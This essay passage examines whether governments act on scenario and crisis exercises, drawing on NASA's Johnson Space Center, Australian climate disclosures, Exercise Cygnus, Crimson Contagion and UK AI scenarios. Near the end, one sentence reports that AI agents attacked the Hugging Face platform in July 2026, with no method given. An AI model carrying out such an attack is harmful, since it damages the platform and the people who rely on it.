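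Public bodies also have trouble deciding who the client is. The European Environment Agency's review describes a comparison of five regional planning exercises in the United States. Those that went badly generally had no clear client with the power to act, or had not involved all the groups whose support they needed. The British AI scenarios are for every department, so no single minister is responsible for responding to them. That may be unavoidable for a general document, but it means each department can assume that another will act.

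### The idea that came back

It can be hard to tell whether leaders listened to a scenario exercise. Leaders at NASA's Johnson Space Center rejected a set of scenarios, but the centre eventually adopted an idea from them. The exercise began in 2005, when the centre's new director asked for a 20-year strategy. Planners deliberately chose a scenario team from outside the centre's leadership. The team proposed three futures, in which the centre would concentrate on managing programmes, on running operations well, or on linking NASA with commercial and international partners.

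Choosing outsiders probably produced ideas the leaders would not have had, but it also made the ideas easier to dismiss. At their 2006 retreat, the leaders replaced the team's scenarios with their own, built around the places astronauts might go. According to Chermack and colleagues, the third idea still came up in discussions during and after the retreat. The centre also formed partnerships, created the post of chief technologist and started new innovation projects, and staff began using terms from the scenarios.

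The centre might have done most of this anyway. NASA retired the space shuttle in 2011 and came to depend on private companies to carry cargo and astronauts, which would have pushed Johnson towards working with them even without the 2005 scenarios. *Logical Incrementalism as a Path to Strategic Agility* (Heracleous, Wawarta and colleagues, 2023) describes NASA as having moved through three strategic alignments over six decades, and suggests that such gradual change can make an organisation agile. Loizos Heracleous also co-wrote the study of the Johnson scenarios, so the two accounts may be compatible. The scenarios could have given people a name for a change already under way.

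Meeting minutes or emails from before the partnerships began would be better evidence than the shared vocabulary, especially if they showed someone citing the scenarios to win an argument over funding. Even if the scenarios did cause the change, it took years, and a labour ministry preparing for AI may not have that long.

### Scenarios written to satisfy a rule

Regulators can try to make managers listen by requiring them to use scenarios. Wade and colleagues studied 24 major Australian companies in six sectors exposed to climate change, using what the companies published about their mandatory climate scenarios. Chermack and colleagues, who edited the journal issue containing the study, report that many of the companies treated the scenarios as a "box-ticking" exercise.

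Most companies gave few details of how they had built their scenarios or what they had assumed. The scenarios used different temperature projections and reference data, so investors had difficulty comparing them, and a company could easily pick one in which it did well. Companies were often vague about how the scenarios had affected their decisions, and only some could point to a specific change in their investments, business model or risk management.

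Wade's team relied on public reports, so they could have missed changes that companies kept private. A company might not want competitors to know which mine it had decided not to open, for example. But companies also have a reason to publicize any sign that they take the climate seriously, and most of these companies reported few.

The rules left the choice of method to the companies, and some relied on outside consultants. When consultants do the thinking, the managers who will make the decisions may learn nothing from it. A government could get the same result by ordering every department to test its plans against the AI scenarios, because most would probably just produce a document. A requirement to name one decision that the department changed, or explain why it changed none, would be harder to satisfy with boilerplate, though some departments would no doubt credit the scenarios with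 decisions they had already made.

### Two rehearsals before Covid

Pandemic exercises offer the closest test of whether governments act on what they learn, because a real pandemic followed soon afterwards.

In 2016, Britain rehearsed for a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The exercise concluded that the country did not yet have the capacity to deal with one, according to The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. Officials therefore had a clear warning more than three years before Covid arrived.

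Heather Hallett, a former judge, led the public inquiry into what happened next. Her team obtained more than 200 witness statements and took evidence from 68 witnesses for the *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024). She found that Britain had not learnt enough from past exercises and outbreaks. Health and social care were running close to or beyond capacity in normal times. The Independent said that no lessons were learnt from Cygnus, which is a stronger claim than Hallett makes in her own summary.

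Hallett also concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its only pandemic strategy, dating from 2011, concentrated on influenza, and officials virtually abandoned it when Covid came. The focus on influenza had also affected what Britain built. According to The Independent, planners assumed that a certain amount of illness and death was inevitable and gave no thought to suppressing the disease. People who believe an infection can't be stopped have little reason to prepare for mass contact tracing, and Hallett found that Britain lacked a system for testing, tracing and isolating people that it could expand in an emergency.

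But planning for influenza explains only part of what went wrong. Officials had learned from Cygnus that Britain lacked the capacity for the kind of severe pandemic they expected, so it would probably have struggled with severe influenza too. A wider set of scenarios might have led them to consider contact tracing, but they would still have needed money to fix the capacity shortage they already knew about.

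A labour ministry could make either mistake. It might plan only for mass dismissals and then face a hiring freeze. Or it might correctly foresee the dismissals and learn from an exercise that it could not process the resulting claims, but fail to fix the problem before the dismissals began.

The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019. In its scenario, tourists spread a new influenza virus from China. Officials declared a pandemic 47 days after the first outbreak, by which time they expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. More than a dozen federal agencies took part, along with several states and hospitals. HuffPost reports that the exercise exposed funding shortfalls, muddled leadership and scarce resources, and that states and cities responded in very different ways.

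A draft of the *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings* is more specific. It reports that the federal government had too few dedicated funding sources for responding to a severe influenza pandemic, and that it was unclear whether states could redirect existing federal grants to the response. Exercises should produce findings like these, because lawyers and budget officials could have checked each one and proposed a remedy.

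Officials had very little time to act on the final report. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is dated January 2020, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had already learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 30 December. HuffPost, citing The New York Times, says the Trump administration took little action on many of the lessons. That is a fair criticism of how officials handled the draft findings, but even an energetic government could hardly have changed the law on federal grants within a few weeks of the final report.

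### Seventy-four exercises

Lack of time is a much weaker excuse for the years before Covid. *Biodefense After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021), by the US Government Accountability Office, counts 74 biological exercises involving several agencies between 2009 and 2019. The auditors read 19 reports, 11 on exercises and eight on the responses to H1N1 influenza, Ebola and Zika. These reports contained more than 500 findings and, together with the early response to Covid, revealed problems that had lasted for years.

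GAO found that this happened partly because agencies did not routinely meet to monitor the results of exercises and real emergencies, so nobody was looking for patterns or for the causes of recurring problems. One agency can fix a faulty phone list by itself, but if three agencies each believe that another one leads the response, someone above them has to decide who does. GAO chose the 19 reports to cover a range of threats and does not treat them as representative. However, its main criticism is of what agencies did with the findings, which does not depend on how often each problem appeared.

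The American record also suggests that real outbreaks lead to funding. *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded*, a New York Times article republished by Pulse Uganda, reports that Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funding during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Some of it went to the small office that later ran the Crimson Contagion exercise, which found that money for the next response was missing.

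The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) concluded that officials and experts had warned for decades about deficient planning. The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, which also criticises a Republican administration, so it is probably somewhat partisan. But its finding about the warnings matches GAO's and does not place the blame on one president alone.

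To address the same stage of the process, Hallett recommends that each British government publish its findings within three months of a pandemic exercise and an action plan within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. She also wants all exercise reports, plans and guidance kept in one archive open to everyone involved in emergency planning. Publication would make findings harder for officials to forget and let anyone check whether a later exercise found the same problem. It would not oblige a finance minister to pay for a solution. Hallett accepts that elected politicians must decide how much to spend on an event that may never happen.

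### Did the rehearsals help at all?

Inquiries are better at finding failures than successes because governments hold them after disasters, when investigators can look for warnings that officials ignored. If an exercise had helped a hospital contain a small outbreak in 2018, nobody would have held an inquiry to find out why. The record of Cygnus and Crimson Contagion therefore shows that exercises were not enough, but not that Britain and America would have done equally well without them.

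Some participants got to use their experience. Dozens of people from Connecticut's health department took part in Crimson Contagion, and Government Technology reports that many of them were leading the state's Covid response a few months later. They may have known whom to call and which forms to fill in, but this doesn't show whether they did better than they would have without the exercise.

Comparing states that took part in the exercise with those that did not might help to answer the question. Government Technology counted 15 participating states. Researchers could measure how quickly each state completed the tasks practised in the exercise, such as requesting federal supplies, when the pandemic required them in March 2020. They would need to allow for how prepared each state was before the exercise, since a well-organised health department is more likely both to join an exercise and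 to cope with a pandemic. The same problem undermines the study of British consultancies. Death rates would be a poor measure, because they also depend on age, housing, earlier illness and when the virus arrived.

Questionnaires after an exercise would not settle the matter either. Participants usually know whether they feel better prepared, but people who feel prepared may still perform badly. Hallett says, for example, that in 2019 people at home and abroad widely believed Britain was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic, and she blames part of its failure on "groupthink" among advisers. An exercise that leaves everyone confident could make such groupthink worse. Cygnus at least indicated that Britain was not well prepared, but officials failed to act on that finding.

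Repeating the exercise would be a more useful check. If the labour ministry finds that it can process only half the claims in its scenario, it should run the test again a year later with a different crisis and different staff, because officials who have learned the first script might do well just by remembering it.

### Has foresight changed governments' plans for AI?

The Government Office for Science says its AI scenarios are in regular demand and that people across the British government have used them widely to test policies. This is evidence that officials have heard the warning, but the foreword and summary of the 2026 edition do not name any policy, budget or emergency plan that changed as a result, and they cite no independent evaluation.

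People can easily mistake evidence that scenarios were used for evidence that they had an effect. Britain's health department, for example, chose three of the five scenarios when it considered how to deploy advanced AI. The department may well have changed its mind about something important, but to learn whether the exercise made a difference, an outsider would need to know what it intended beforehand and what it decided afterwards. Governments often have good reasons to keep early policy work private, but this leaves the public relying on the account of the office that wrote the scenarios.

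The Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes how the UK government recommends that departments use the scenarios. Departments should ask how they would meet their objectives in each scenario, work out what they would need to monitor, and test their plans. They should also consider which future would be best, discuss how people elsewhere might see the scenarios, and identify what Britain can influence. The government also recommends "backcasting", in which a team chooses a desirable future and works backwards to the steps needed to reach it.

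This advice is sensible for the early part of the process, because a team that followed it would know what to watch for and where its plan was weak. But none of the six actions requires a department to set aside money, put a named official in charge of each weakness or publish what it changed. Cygnus and Crimson Contagion had also shown officials where their plans were weak, but the difficulty came afterwards.

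American exercises on AI leave a similar gap. RAND's reports list capabilities that participants wanted the government to have, such as a quick way to trace an attack, but these lists don't show what anyone went on to build. In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether anyone who responded drew on an earlier exercise. Investigators could find out by asking the responders which plans, contacts and legal powers they used, and where each came from. If a security team had met the right official at a RAND game the year before, that would be a small but real benefit.

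Outsiders could also borrow the method of the Australian climate study. They would read each department's strategies and spending plans from before and after it used the AI scenarios, and look for specific decisions that the department justified by citing the scenarios. In our labour ministry, a new budget line for emergency payments would count as such a decision, but not a paragraph saying that the ministry "considered a range of AI futures".

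A fair comparison between departments would be difficult because the Government Office for Science offers help to any department that wants it. Those that ask may already be the most worried about AI, and might have prepared without the scenarios. The office could randomly choose which interested teams receive a workshop this year and which wait until next year. After several months, reviewers who did not know which teams had attended could grade each team's plan on whether it has a trigger, a budget and a person in charge. A good plan still might not work in an emergency, but comparing the grades would give much better evidence than counting the departments that had used the scenarios.

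The labour ministry can apply the pandemic lesson without waiting for that experiment. For each weakness it finds, it could record who must fix it, what that will cost, who can approve the spending, and when someone will test the fix. Hallett's deadlines are probably too long for this purpose. If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will roughly triple in the six months she allows for an action plan.

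The ministry should also invite treasury officials to the exercise. After watching a payment system fail, they may be more willing to fund a better one. If they refuse, the ministry will learn before the layoffs begin that it needs another plan.
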